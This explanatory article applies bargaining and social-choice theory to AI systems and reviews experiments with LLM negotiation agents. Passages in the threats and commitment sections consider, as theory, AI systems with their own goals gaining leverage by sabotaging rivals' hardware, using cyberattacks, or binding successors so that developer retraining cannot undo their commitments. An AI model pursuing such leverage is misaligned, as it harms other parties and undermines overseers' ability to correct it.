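# Bargaining power and preference aggregation across many AI systems

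## What do bargaining and preference aggregation mean for AI systems?

Bargaining is how parties with partly conflicting aims settle on one of several agreements that would leave all of them better off. Preference aggregation means combining the preferences of many parties into one decision or ranking, by a vote, a formula or some other rule. Economists, mathematicians and political theorists developed the theory of both with people, firms and states in mind, but it also applies to AI systems when several of them, with different goals or instructions, have to share resources or act together. What they do depends on how much power each has and on the rule that combines their preferences. An AI system counts as one party here even if it runs as many copies (running instances of the same trained model).

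### A, B and C divide a computing cluster

Three AI systems, A, B and C, must agree on how to use 100 units of computing power. A wants to design drugs, B wants to forecast the weather, C wants to prove theorems, and none of them cares about the work of the other two. A controls enough hardware to run 30 units by itself, B controls enough to run 10, and C controls none. The remaining 60 units work only if all three take part.

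Analysing this requires expressing the goals as numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the party prefers. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the starting point of modern bargaining theory, is built on such functions. Suppose each system's utility is the number of units that go to its own goal. Then B is indifferent between 30 units for certain and a coin toss between 10 and 50. If A gets 50 and B gets 30, these numbers don't show which of them is better off, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged.

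If the talks fail, A gets 30, B gets 10 and C gets 0. This is the disagreement point: what each party gets if no agreement is reached. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, draws attention to an asymmetry here. An agreement needs the consent of everyone, whereas any single party can bring about disagreement by refusing. (With three or more parties this is often too simple, since A and B might go ahead without C. The example rules that out by making the 60 extra units depend on all three.)

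The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. In the example, it consists of every split that uses all 100 units. A split of 40, 30 and 20 is not on the frontier because ten units go unused. Being on the frontier is only a weak reason to choose an outcome, since giving all 100 units to A is on it too. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which deals with parties bargaining over control of a shared AI system, gives the same example with nations. A policy that maximises one player's utility and ignores the other's is Pareto optimal, but nobody would expect two nations to agree on it.

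Choosing among the points on the frontier takes a further criterion, such as a welfare function, which is a formula that combines all parties' utilities into one score for each outcome. Many of these formulas allow bargaining weights, which set how much each party's utility counts in the joint decision. Even in this small case, the choice of formula makes a large difference.

| Welfare function to maximise | Split between A, B and C |
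|---|---|
| Sum of the utilities, equal weights | All splits of the full 100 units tie |
| Sum of the utilities, A's counted twice | 100, 0, 0 |
| Lowest of the three utilities | 33⅓ each |
| Product of the gains over the disagreement point | 50, 30, 20 |

Maximizing the product of the gains gives the Nash bargaining solution, which leaves each system here 20 units above its fallback. Maximizing the sum with A's utility counted twice leaves B with nothing, and B would refuse because it can have 10 units by walking away. Kıbrıs attributes this problem to the sum itself, which ignores the disagreement point. The remedy is to consider only outcomes that leave every party at least as well off as disagreement would. With A's utility still counted twice, that gives A, B and C 90, 10 and 0 units, which B and C could accept, though neither gains anything over disagreement. The sum also depends on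 the scale of the numbers. If B's utility is recorded in tenths of a unit, every figure for B becomes ten times as large. Maximizing the equal-weight sum then gives B the whole cluster, while maximizing the product of the gains still gives the split of 50, 30 and 20.

### Consent and rules

Bargaining theory starts from the parties' consent, while social choice theory starts from a rule for combining their inputs. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a two-party bargaining problem only by the set of possible agreements and the disagreement point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as the study of how individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgments, become collective outputs. In its simplest form, an aggregation rule assigns a decision to every possible combination of votes. Under majority rule, each vote between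 two options counts as +1 or −1, and the sign of the total determines the decision. Weighted majority rule first multiplies each vote by that voter's weight. A dictatorship is also an aggregation rule, in which the decision always equals the vote of one fixed individual. None of these rules requires a voter to consent to the particular result.

In the field's most famous theorem, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking satisfies five conditions that all look reasonable. Arrow called such methods "social welfare functions", but they differ from the welfare functions in the table, which need utility numbers rather than rankings as input.

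The two theories meet, and one can get to the meeting point from either end.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that every point on the Pareto frontier maximises a weighted sum of utilities for some set of weights. In the example as it stands, this is not very informative, because equal weights fit every split. But the frontier curves if each system's utility is the square root of the number of units it gets, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before. If the three systems then bargain their way to 50, 30 and 20 units, exactly one set of weights fits that split: about 0.42 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.26 for C.

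The same work gives a reason why efficient agreements have this form, assuming that the effects of different parties' actions add up. Suppose A and B each run their own machines and can do work for each other. A can produce 2 units of utility for B by giving up 1 unit of its own, while B can produce only 1 for A by giving up 1. If A gives up 1 and B gives up 1.5, each gains 0.5. Trades like this can benefit both parties until they trade off their utilities at the same rate, which happens when both act on the same weights.

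When options are discrete, a Pareto optimal deal may not maximize any weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Suppose two parties have three possible deals, worth 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. The last deal is Pareto optimal, but with weights that sum to 1 it always scores 4, while one of the lopsided deals scores at least 5. If the parties can agree to toss a coin between the lopsided deals, each expects 5, and the deal worth 4 and 4 is no longer Pareto optimal. Bargaining theorists usually assume that such lotteries are available, but AI systems might not be able to agree on one or stick to the result.

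So one can describe a bargain after the fact as if a planner had imposed it using certain weights. Those weights may reflect only who had the better fallback. The description doesn't imply that anyone chose them or that they are fair.

If A, B and C decide by majority with one vote each, B and C can award themselves 50 units apiece and leave A with none. But A would then leave with its 30 units, and B and C would return to 10 and 0. B and C can therefore get at most 70 units between them by voting. C, however, has nothing to go back to, so it does better by staying under any rule that gives it even one unit. When parties are free to leave, a voting rule needs the consent of those strong enough to leave, but it can bind the others on much worse terms.

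### Three cases that look alike

Preference aggregation in AI can mean that a single system combines the preferences of many people. *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* (Conitzer, 2024) discusses this problem alongside interactions among many AI agents. Developers train language models partly on human feedback, and the people who judge the model's answers disagree. Somebody has to decide whose judgments count and how to combine them, but often the training method settles this without anyone having thought of it as a vote. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a model on pairwise comparisons. Under idealised conditions, this method favours answers in proportion to a version of their Borda score, which counts how often an answer beats the alternatives. According to the chapter, these conditions often fail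 in practice, for instance when the comparisons include too many long answers.

The developer picks the aggregation rule, and an annotator who walks away gives up a say in the result without gaining any leverage over it, so the annotators here are not bargaining. Bargaining power among AI systems is a different subject, but it uses many tools from preference aggregation, including voting rules and welfare functions.

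In a second situation, AI systems have goals of their own, which nobody assigned or which differ from what the developer intended. This situation lies mostly in the future. The theory requires such systems to make choices consistent enough for a utility function to describe, but it doesn't require them to have feelings, or goals in any deep sense. Nash also assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equal in bargaining skill and fully informed of each other's preferences. He called these assumptions idealisations, and there is no obvious reason why a mixed population of AI systems would satisfy them. The disagreement point in this situation is whatever the system could secure for itself, by any means open to it, if it refused to cooperate.

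Similar goals do not guarantee good outcomes when AI systems interact. Conitzer describes a game between two agents whose utility functions almost exactly match humanity's but differ slightly from each other. The game's only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by deviating alone, is terrible for both agents and for humanity. Averaging the two utility functions would not reveal this problem, because it arises from the agents choosing separately.

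Some AI systems negotiate on behalf of a person or organisation, such as a shopper or a firm, known as the principal. The disagreement point is what the principal gets if its agent fails to reach a deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

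Two systems that were both built to be fair can still come into conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that train their negotiating systems separately and then let them meet. In its simplest example, two systems must choose the same convention from a choice of two. One convention gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, the other gives 2 and 2, and a mismatch gives both zero. A system trained to maximise the sum of payoffs will choose the first, while a system trained to raise the lowest payoff will choose the second, so both get zero even though each follows a reasonable principle. A third principle, maximising the product of payoffs, favours a coin toss between the conventions, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. In the paper's experiments with learning agents, policies that could switch between principles cooperated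 significantly more often. Some failures remained, because a system flexible enough to compromise is also easier to exploit.

Systems with their own goals are easy to confuse with systems acting for principals, because the same model can appear in both roles. For example, two copies of one model may negotiate opposite sides of a sale. They are two parties if one follows the buyer's instructions and the other follows the seller's. But if both are pursuing a goal that came from their shared training, they are one party, and no real bargaining takes place.

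AI agents already negotiate on behalf of people and organisations, though it is hard to tell how widely. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on Claude models struck 186 deals over real belongings for 69 employees, with no human intervention once trading had begun. The payments trade publication PYMNTS reports in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) that agents are already negotiating supplier contracts. Hammond and colleagues reported in early 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents were trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders, but that such groups were still relatively rare. Researchers have also built artificial markets to study this behaviour in advance. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which agents for consumers and businesses search, negotiate and pay, using synthetic data.

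The vendor Cognizant is less confident. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), which Cognizant published two months after the PYMNTS article, says that agents able to complete transactions are not yet practical, partly because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices. Both accounts could be right if a person or a fixed program still has to approve the terms the agents negotiate.

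Cognizant's demonstration uses the fixed-program approach and combines bargaining with social choice. Language models do the searching and talking, but a short program sets the price. The buyer's side files a private spending ceiling, and the seller's side has a private floor. If the floor is above the ceiling, there is no agreement. Otherwise the program applies the Nash solution with equal weights, which in this simple case means the midpoint. For a travel package with a floor of $910 and a ceiling of $1,000, the price is $955, and the buyer can still decline. Even with equal weights, the price depends on each side's limit. A seller with a floor of $960 would have got $980 for the same trip.

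## What gives one AI system more bargaining power than another?

If the computing cluster from the earlier example has only A and B, the 60 units that neither can run alone now work whenever they agree. They therefore have 100 units to divide, with a disagreement point of 30 for A and 10 for B. The Nash bargaining solution maximises (a − 30) × (b − 10), where a and b are the units that A and B receive. The gains add up to 60, and their product is highest when each is 30, so A gets 60 units and B gets 40.

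Nash did not start from the product. He wrote down conditions that an agreement between two rational bargainers should meet, then proved that only the maximum of the product meets them all. *Bargaining via Weber's law*, a 2024 paper, lists four axioms under their modern names:

- Pareto optimality: the parties don't settle for an agreement if another one would be better for both.
- Invariance to affine utility transformations: rescaling a party's utility numbers doesn't change the agreement.
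- Symmetry: if the possible gains look the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change what they choose.

Pareto optimality and symmetry are enough to determine how A and B split the 60 extra units. Pareto optimality means that all 60 are allocated, and symmetry means that A and B gain equally, because every possible division is also possible with their roles swapped. Each system therefore gains 30.

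The other two axioms matter once the parties differ in their attitude to risk. Suppose B values extra units at their square root, which makes it indifferent between 15 extra units for certain and a coin toss between 60 and none. The product is now highest when A gains 40 units and B gains 20. Nash's proof starts by rescaling both utility functions so that this agreement counts as a gain of 1 for each side. On the new scale, no available agreement has gains that sum to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first agreement would then have a higher product. Now imagine a larger, symmetric set of agreements in which the gains can sum to 2 but no more. Symmetry and Pareto optimality pick a gain of 1 for each party. That agreement is also in the original, smaller set, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is the solution there too. (The last step is open to dispute, and Kalai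 and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different solution.)

B's caution thus lowers its share from 40 units to 30 and raises the other party's from 60 to 70. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, gets an effect in the same direction from a different model, in which each party chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the risk that talks collapse. The more risk-averse party ends up with the smaller share. An AI system's instructions can make it cautious in this way. If its principal has told it not to come back without a deal, it will give up a lot to avoid a breakdown, however capable it is.

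### The bargaining weights

Symmetry is the only axiom of the four that compares the two parties, and Nash described it as expressing equal bargaining skill. Without symmetry, the parties could just as well maximise a weighted product, (a − 30)^w × (b − 10)^(1 − w), where w is A's bargaining weight. If utility is again linear in units and w is 2/3, A gets two thirds of the extra 60 units, and the split is 70 and 30.

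The remaining axioms allow any w between 0 and 1. Multiplying B's utility by ten multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking of agreements doesn't change. The agreement with the highest score also still has the highest score after other agreements drop out. Anbarci and Sun credit these weighted solutions to a 1972 paper by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

So the axioms leave A's weight open, and it has to come from facts about the parties that their utility functions and fallbacks don't capture. Inferring the weight from the final deal doesn't explain the deal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) objects that explaining outcomes by "bargaining power" is true but useless if the term only means that "negotiations are won by those who win". The inference can also mislead, because a split of 70 and 30 fits both a B with half of A's weight and the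 cautious B with equal weight.

The weights can be read as a head count. If two parties with A's goal bargain with one B, the product of gains includes A's gain twice, which is equivalent to weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) connected the weights to replications of this kind. But an AI system doesn't double its weight just by running twice as many copies. Copies with the same goals are one party, and B has no reason to accept a count that A can raise at will. Extra copies can give A more power only through something B can't ignore.

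### Patience

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes a second way to find a solution: model the negotiation itself as a game. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) does this for two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one. Delay makes a deal worth less, and each player's discount factor is the fraction of the deal's value that remains if it comes one round later.

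Let d1 and d2 be the discount factors of the first and second proposer. Suppose the first proposer keeps x when it makes the offer, and the second would keep y when its own turn comes. The second proposer can get y by waiting a round, which is worth d2 × y now, so the first has to offer that much and no more: 1 − x = d2 × y. The same reasoning in the next round gives 1 − y = d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

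x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

If A proposes first with a discount factor of 0.95 and B's is 0.90, A gets 69% of the pie. B accepts 31% because if it refused, it would get 34.5% a round later, which is worth 31% to it now. The players agree at once, but the terms depend on how much each would lose by waiting.

| Discount factors of A and B | A's share if A proposes first | A's share if B proposes first |
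|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 69% | 66% |
| As in the row above, but with offers ten times as frequent | 67% | 67% |

Going first gives only a small advantage here, which shrinks as offers come faster, while the difference in patience keeps its full effect. In the limit, A gets about 67% of the extra 60 units, almost exactly what it gets with bargaining weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Patience is therefore one concrete source of the weights that the axioms don't determine.

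*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) links the two approaches. It models one version of bargaining in which players hurry to settle because they are impatient, and another in which they hurry because talks might break down after any rejection. In both, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

An AI system can be fast and still impatient. Two systems that trade offers every millisecond lose almost nothing per round, but their relative bargaining power still depends on which of them loses value faster, as the last row of the table shows. For a system that acts for a principal, the rate of loss depends mostly on the principal's situation. An agent booking a flight for tomorrow morning is in a hurry no matter how quickly it thinks. A system with goals of its own might be impatient because its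 developer is about to replace it. Greater capability could even weaken a system's position. If A can put extra computing power to much better use than B can, A may lose more from each day without a deal.

Rubinstein also analyzed the case where each round costs a player a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the pie. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it gets everything, however small the difference. If its cost is higher, it gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost. So if A pays 2 units per round and B pays 1, and A makes the first offer, A ends up with 1 of the 60 extra units. Real negotiations are unlikely to be this extreme. But the cost of a round could be the cost of running the AI system, which would give a small, cheap system an advantage over a large, expensive one.

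These results depend heavily on the rules of the negotiation. If the rules allow only two offers and neither side loses anything by waiting, whoever makes the last offer can take nearly everything. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can visibly commit to a minimum share before each round. When committing barely lowers a player's payoff, the small advantage of going first passes to the player who goes second. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the players' actions affect each other while they disagree. The game can then have several equilibria, so patience alone no longer determines the split. Two AI systems that share a network or a market while they negotiate also affect each other in this way. An operator that writes the protocol for a marketplace of AI agents therefore has some influence over who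 does well in it.

### Fallbacks and outside options

Control of compute affects a bargain most directly through the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of compute, and could run 30 and 10 units alone. If they have equal weights and value units linearly, A gets half of the total plus half the difference between the two fallbacks, or (100 + 30 − 10) / 2 = 60. If A could run 50 units alone, it would get 70. Each extra unit that A can run without B therefore adds half a unit to A's share, while hardware that works only with B's cooperation adds nothing to A's fallback. A system that negotiates for a buyer with no other supplier has a poor fallback, however skilled it is.

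The fallback in this formula should be what a system gets while the talks continue, which for A is 30 units. It should not be an outside option, which A can take only by leaving for good. Suppose a third system, D, offers A 55 units if it abandons B. Using 55 as A's fallback would give A 72.5 units. But A already expects 60 from B, so its threat to leave for 55 is not credible, and the deal should stay the same. If D offers 65, B has to match that, and the split becomes 65 and 35. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) derived the prediction that an outside option is irrelevant unless a bargainer would actually take it. The prediction did well in their experiment compared with the usual method of treating the option as a disagreement point.

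An AI system running a thousand copies can ask a thousand sellers for a price at the same time, which no human shopper can do. But the search improves its deal only if it finds a better offer than the seller it is bargaining with was going to make anyway.

With three or more parties, a group can also threaten to leave together. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, treat what the group could get by leaving as a constraint on the agreement and don't subtract it from the group's gains as they would a fallback. In the original example with C, the split was 50, 30 and 20. If A and B could run 75 units without C, the split would stay the same, since they already get 80 together. If they could run 85, C would have to give up some of its 20.

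### Private information

So far A and B have known everything about each other. If only B knows how much hardware it owns, it can claim to have 20 units instead of 10, and if A believes this, the formula gives B 45 units instead of 40. Buyers have a similar incentive to misreport in the fixed-program marketplace that Cognizant demonstrated, where the price is the midpoint between the seller's floor and the buyer's ceiling. With a floor of $910, a buyer who would pay $1,000 but files a ceiling of $960 pays $935 instead of $955. But if the floor turns out to be $970, the buyer loses a purchase that would have suited both sides.

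An AI system's bargaining power depends on how well it can hide its own information and guess the other side's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* that almost all frontier language models close the deals they should, but that the models differ in how well they infer the other side's hidden limits and in how much of the surplus they win.

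Schelling points out that it is easier to prove something true than something false, because a true claim can survive an audit. Inspectable code therefore helps an AI system whose position is strong. A system that has other buyers waiting can show its records, or let the other side examine the program that will decide which offers to accept. But the same access can reveal the lowest offer it would accept. If system B obtains a copy of system A's model and instructions, it can test offers on the copy until it finds the lowest one A will accept. A could lose most of the surplus this way even if it is much more capable than B.

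Some information loses its value when disclosed. System A may have found a flaw in system B's defences that would give A an advantage in a conflict, but if A describes the flaw, B will fix it. In principle, B could promise A a larger share if a neutral checker confirms the advantage. Both systems would have to trust the checker, and A would also have to trust B's promise and reveal at least that there is something to check.

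### Threats

In the 1950 theory, the disagreement point is given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to cases in which the parties can change that point. Each party first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and these threats determine the disagreement point from which they bargain.

Suppose A can disable B's hardware at a cost of 5 units to itself. Without a deal, A would then have 25 units and B would have none. The gains from agreement rise to 75 units, and splitting them equally leaves A with 62.5 and B with 37.5. A ends up 2.5 units better off than before without carrying out the threat.

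The threat works because the split depends only on the difference between the fallbacks, which the threat raises from 20 to 25. A would gain from any threat that lowers its own fallback by less than it lowers B's, so here it could give up as much as 10 units to destroy B's 10. B can also choose a threat, and in choosing threats the two systems are pure opponents, because any change in the difference that helps A hurts B. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, split the problem in this way into a cooperative part, here the 100 units, and a competitive part, the contest over the difference. They show that when the parties can transfer utility to each other and know everything relevant about the game, all the major solutions with variable threats give the same answer.

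B has reason to doubt A's threat, because if B refuses anyway, carrying it out only loses A another 5 units. Nash's model assumes that the parties are bound by their threats. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts along the way. In a single encounter it remains a serious difficulty. If B refuses because it thinks A is bluffing, and A carries out the threat, A gets 25 and B gets 0, instead of 60 and 40.

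AI systems that act for principals mostly operate under laws and contracts that rule out sabotage, although they can still threaten to sue or to cancel other orders. Models of bargaining based on threats matter more for systems that have their own goals and are not subject to any court. *Endogenous bargaining power*, by Esteban and Sákovics, presents a theory for any number of parties in which an agreement reflects how open conflict would turn out. On this view, a system's power depends on how much damage it can do and how much it can withstand, so skill at cyberattacks or control over computers that others rent could matter more than skill at negotiating. A system that its developer has reliably trained never to make such threats gives up whatever it could have gained by making them.

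### Commitment

Threats are one example of a broader tactic, which is to commit oneself in advance. Schelling argues that when many agreements would be better for both sides than none, the advantage goes to whoever can give up the freedom to retreat. If A can make it impossible for itself to accept fewer than 85 units, and B knows this, B will take the remaining 15 rather than its fallback of 10. If B manages to commit first to at least 60 units, A will take 40 rather than its fallback of 30. If both commit at the same moment, they can't agree, and they get only their fallbacks of 30 and 10.

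In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This commitment is vulnerable because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet.

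An AI system's developer or principal is a third party of this kind. An agent may have firm instructions not to go above a certain price, but they don't commit it to that limit if the other side can reach the principal and ask for an exception. The instructions work best when the other side can see that the principal can't be reached until after the deadline. Narrow authority can also protect an agent. Schelling describes trade delegates who have no power to discuss anything except the goods on the agenda, so threats about other goods don't work on them. Likewise, an AI agent that can only buy office paper is hard to blackmail over anything else.

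A system with its own goals may also not last long enough to keep its commitments. If its developer can retrain or replace it next month, the other side can rely on those commitments only until then, unless the system can bind its successors. It might do so by building the commitment into a successor while the other side watches. A system that its developer can overwrite at any time can't offer this, so the systems that are easiest to correct are also the worst at making credible long-term threats and promises, unless the developer backs them.

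The other side also has to be able to see a commitment, and inspectable code helps most with this. But some systems are hard to understand even when they can be inspected. A twenty-line script that rejects every price below $900 is completely transparent. Nobody can yet reliably tell from a large language model's weights what it will do in every negotiation, so a commitment never to give in is less credible from the model than from the script.

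The number of copies also matters. Schelling notes that a union dealing with many employers can say that if it gives way to one, it will have to give way to all, while a company dealing with only one union can't. An AI system with ten thousand copies in ten thousand negotiations can say the same thing more credibly than a union, since all the copies follow the same policy. This only works if the other parties hear about concessions, so a counterparty who wants a discount should offer to keep it secret.

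A party doesn't need to be clever to gain from commitment. According to Schelling, intelligence, debating skill and financial resources are often a handicap in bargaining. A government too weak to collect its taxes may receive aid that a stronger one would not get, and a threat has no effect on someone who can't understand it. Suppose B is a simple script that asks for 65 units and rejects anything else, while A is far more capable. Even if A understands the situation fully, accepting leaves it with 35 units and refusing leaves it with 30, so it does better to accept. B then gets 65 units, compared with 40 under the symmetric Nash solution.

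The script does have weaknesses that a more capable system could avoid. If A owned 40 units instead of 30, it would reject an offer of 35, and B would be left with its 10. Two such scripts would never reach a deal. A can also refuse B's demand if it expects to meet many scripts like B. It loses 5 units each time, but once developers know that A always refuses such demands, a script that demands 65 units gets them only 10, so they have a reason to write one that asks for 40.

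## Do more capable AI systems get better deals in practice?

In theory, a short script can out-bargain a far more capable system, so experiments are needed to show how much capability helps. When two models come from the same developer, the more capable one usually gets better terms. This pattern is much less reliable across developers, and an agent's training or instructions can matter more than its general ability. The experiments so far use agents that act for a principal or play a role the experimenters chose, so the results may not apply to systems with their own goals.

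### Project Deal

Anthropic ran Project Deal in its San Francisco office for one week in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each of 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings on Slack and haggled in ordinary language without consulting the employees they represented.

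The same market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus runs. They didn't learn which run was real, or that the models differed, until they had filled in a survey. The models were assigned at random, so Opus agents can't have done better just because their principals had nicer things to sell.

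For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Those are large differences in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. For example, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35.

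People were randomly assigned agents, but the agents were not randomly matched with trading partners. Anthropic notes that the price effects could be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. That would still help their principals, but the advantage would come from searching rather than haggling. Since each item could sell only once, Opus users may also have made some deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. In that case, the advantage would shrink once everyone had Opus.

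The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each run, 17 put the Opus run higher and 11 put the Haiku run higher. That split could easily happen by chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for the Opus results.

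Some participants asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to open with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. The difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for that. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because participants chose their own instructions. Asking for a high price is also a way to bargain aggressively, so adjusting for it may remove part of the effect.

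The experiment covered volunteers at one firm, who traded cheap second-hand goods with their colleagues using money from Anthropic. They had little reason to trick each other's agents. The same developer makes and sells both models, so the result can't show whether a more capable model would beat a weaker one from another company.

### Buyers and sellers in simulated shops

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, compared more models under tighter control, though without real trades. In each game, two agents negotiate over one product, such as a car, an electronic device or a house. Both know the retail price, but only the seller knows the wholesale cost. The buyer makes the first offer, and the agents take turns for up to 30 rounds. The buyer's budget ranges from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. When the budget is below the wholesale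 cost, the right result is no deal. Nine models played both roles against every model, including themselves, over 50 products.

OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as a buyer and lowered its price very little as a seller, while the much older GPT-3.5 did worst overall. But as a seller, o3 closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit, about 13 times that of GPT-3.5.

Such models differ in many ways besides capability, so Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models got better prices in both roles, whether they negotiated with each other or with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study. This comparison comes closer than any other in the paper to varying size alone.

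The choice of model mattered much more for the seller than for the buyer. When GPT-3.5 was always the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was always the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. The researchers also took deals between two DeepSeek-R1 agents as a baseline and replaced one side with a weaker model. A weaker buyer paid 1% to 2% more, while a weaker seller received 7% to 14% less. (These are averages over sums of money, so the houses count for far more than the electronics.)

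One possible reason is that the seller starts from a published price and can do well by refusing to lower it, whereas the buyer has to find something that changes the seller's mind. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in a simpler game. One agent holds $100 and is told to keep as much as it can, and another asks it to give money to a cause. Fifteen agents played both roles against each other in 1,049 games. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, and which agent asked for it explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

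Bargaining theory has little to add about this game, because the holder loses nothing by refusing and so should give nothing. Holders gave nothing in 47% of games and gave away everything in 11%. The holders that lost least tended to refuse the first request. When the first concession was more than $50, the holder lost the whole sum in 95% of cases. Some of the holders' apparent bargaining skill may therefore just be willingness to refuse.

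### Models from the same developer and from different ones

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a standard supply-chain problem. A manufacturer can make a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer can sell it for $60. The two agents negotiate how many units the retailer will order and how much it will pay in total. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. The agents have ten rounds to agree, and neither earns anything if they fail.

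Part of the study pairs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus, which is both sides' combined profit from the contract.

| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

The stronger buyer gets more in both rows, and the stronger seller leaves the buyer with less in both columns. When each model plays itself, GPT-5.2 gets less as a buyer (37.9%) than GPT-5-mini (41.9%) because it faces a stronger seller, so those two numbers alone don't show which model is the better buyer. A stronger seller lowers the buyer's share by 7 to 14 points, while a stronger buyer raises it by 3 to 10. This fits the finding of Zhu and colleagues that the seller's model matters more, though the difference is much smaller here.

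GPT-5.2 seems to do better as a seller partly because it holds out longer. Its negotiations with GPT-5-mini lasted almost half a round longer on average when it was the seller than when it was the buyer. As the seller, GPT-5.2 earned $931 per contract, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini.

Capability no longer predicted which model got more when the two came from different developers. Liang and Xu paired the three companies' most capable models with each other in both roles. These models are almost equal by one measure of competence, since each captured more than 98% of the available surplus when it played itself. But they did very differently at dividing the surplus.

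| Against the other two developers' models | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max did well as a buyer but was by far the weakest seller. When it played against itself, the buyer took 91% of the surplus, probably in large part because the seller gave in easily. Gemini-3-Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offers, which worked well against models with softer counteroffers.

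A model's average score as a buyer or seller can mislead anyone choosing an agent, because it depends on which model was on the other side. When models from two developers swapped roles as buyer and seller, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 points, about as much as when GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini swapped roles. Liang and Xu can't tell which differences in training are responsible, and they didn't test models from Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

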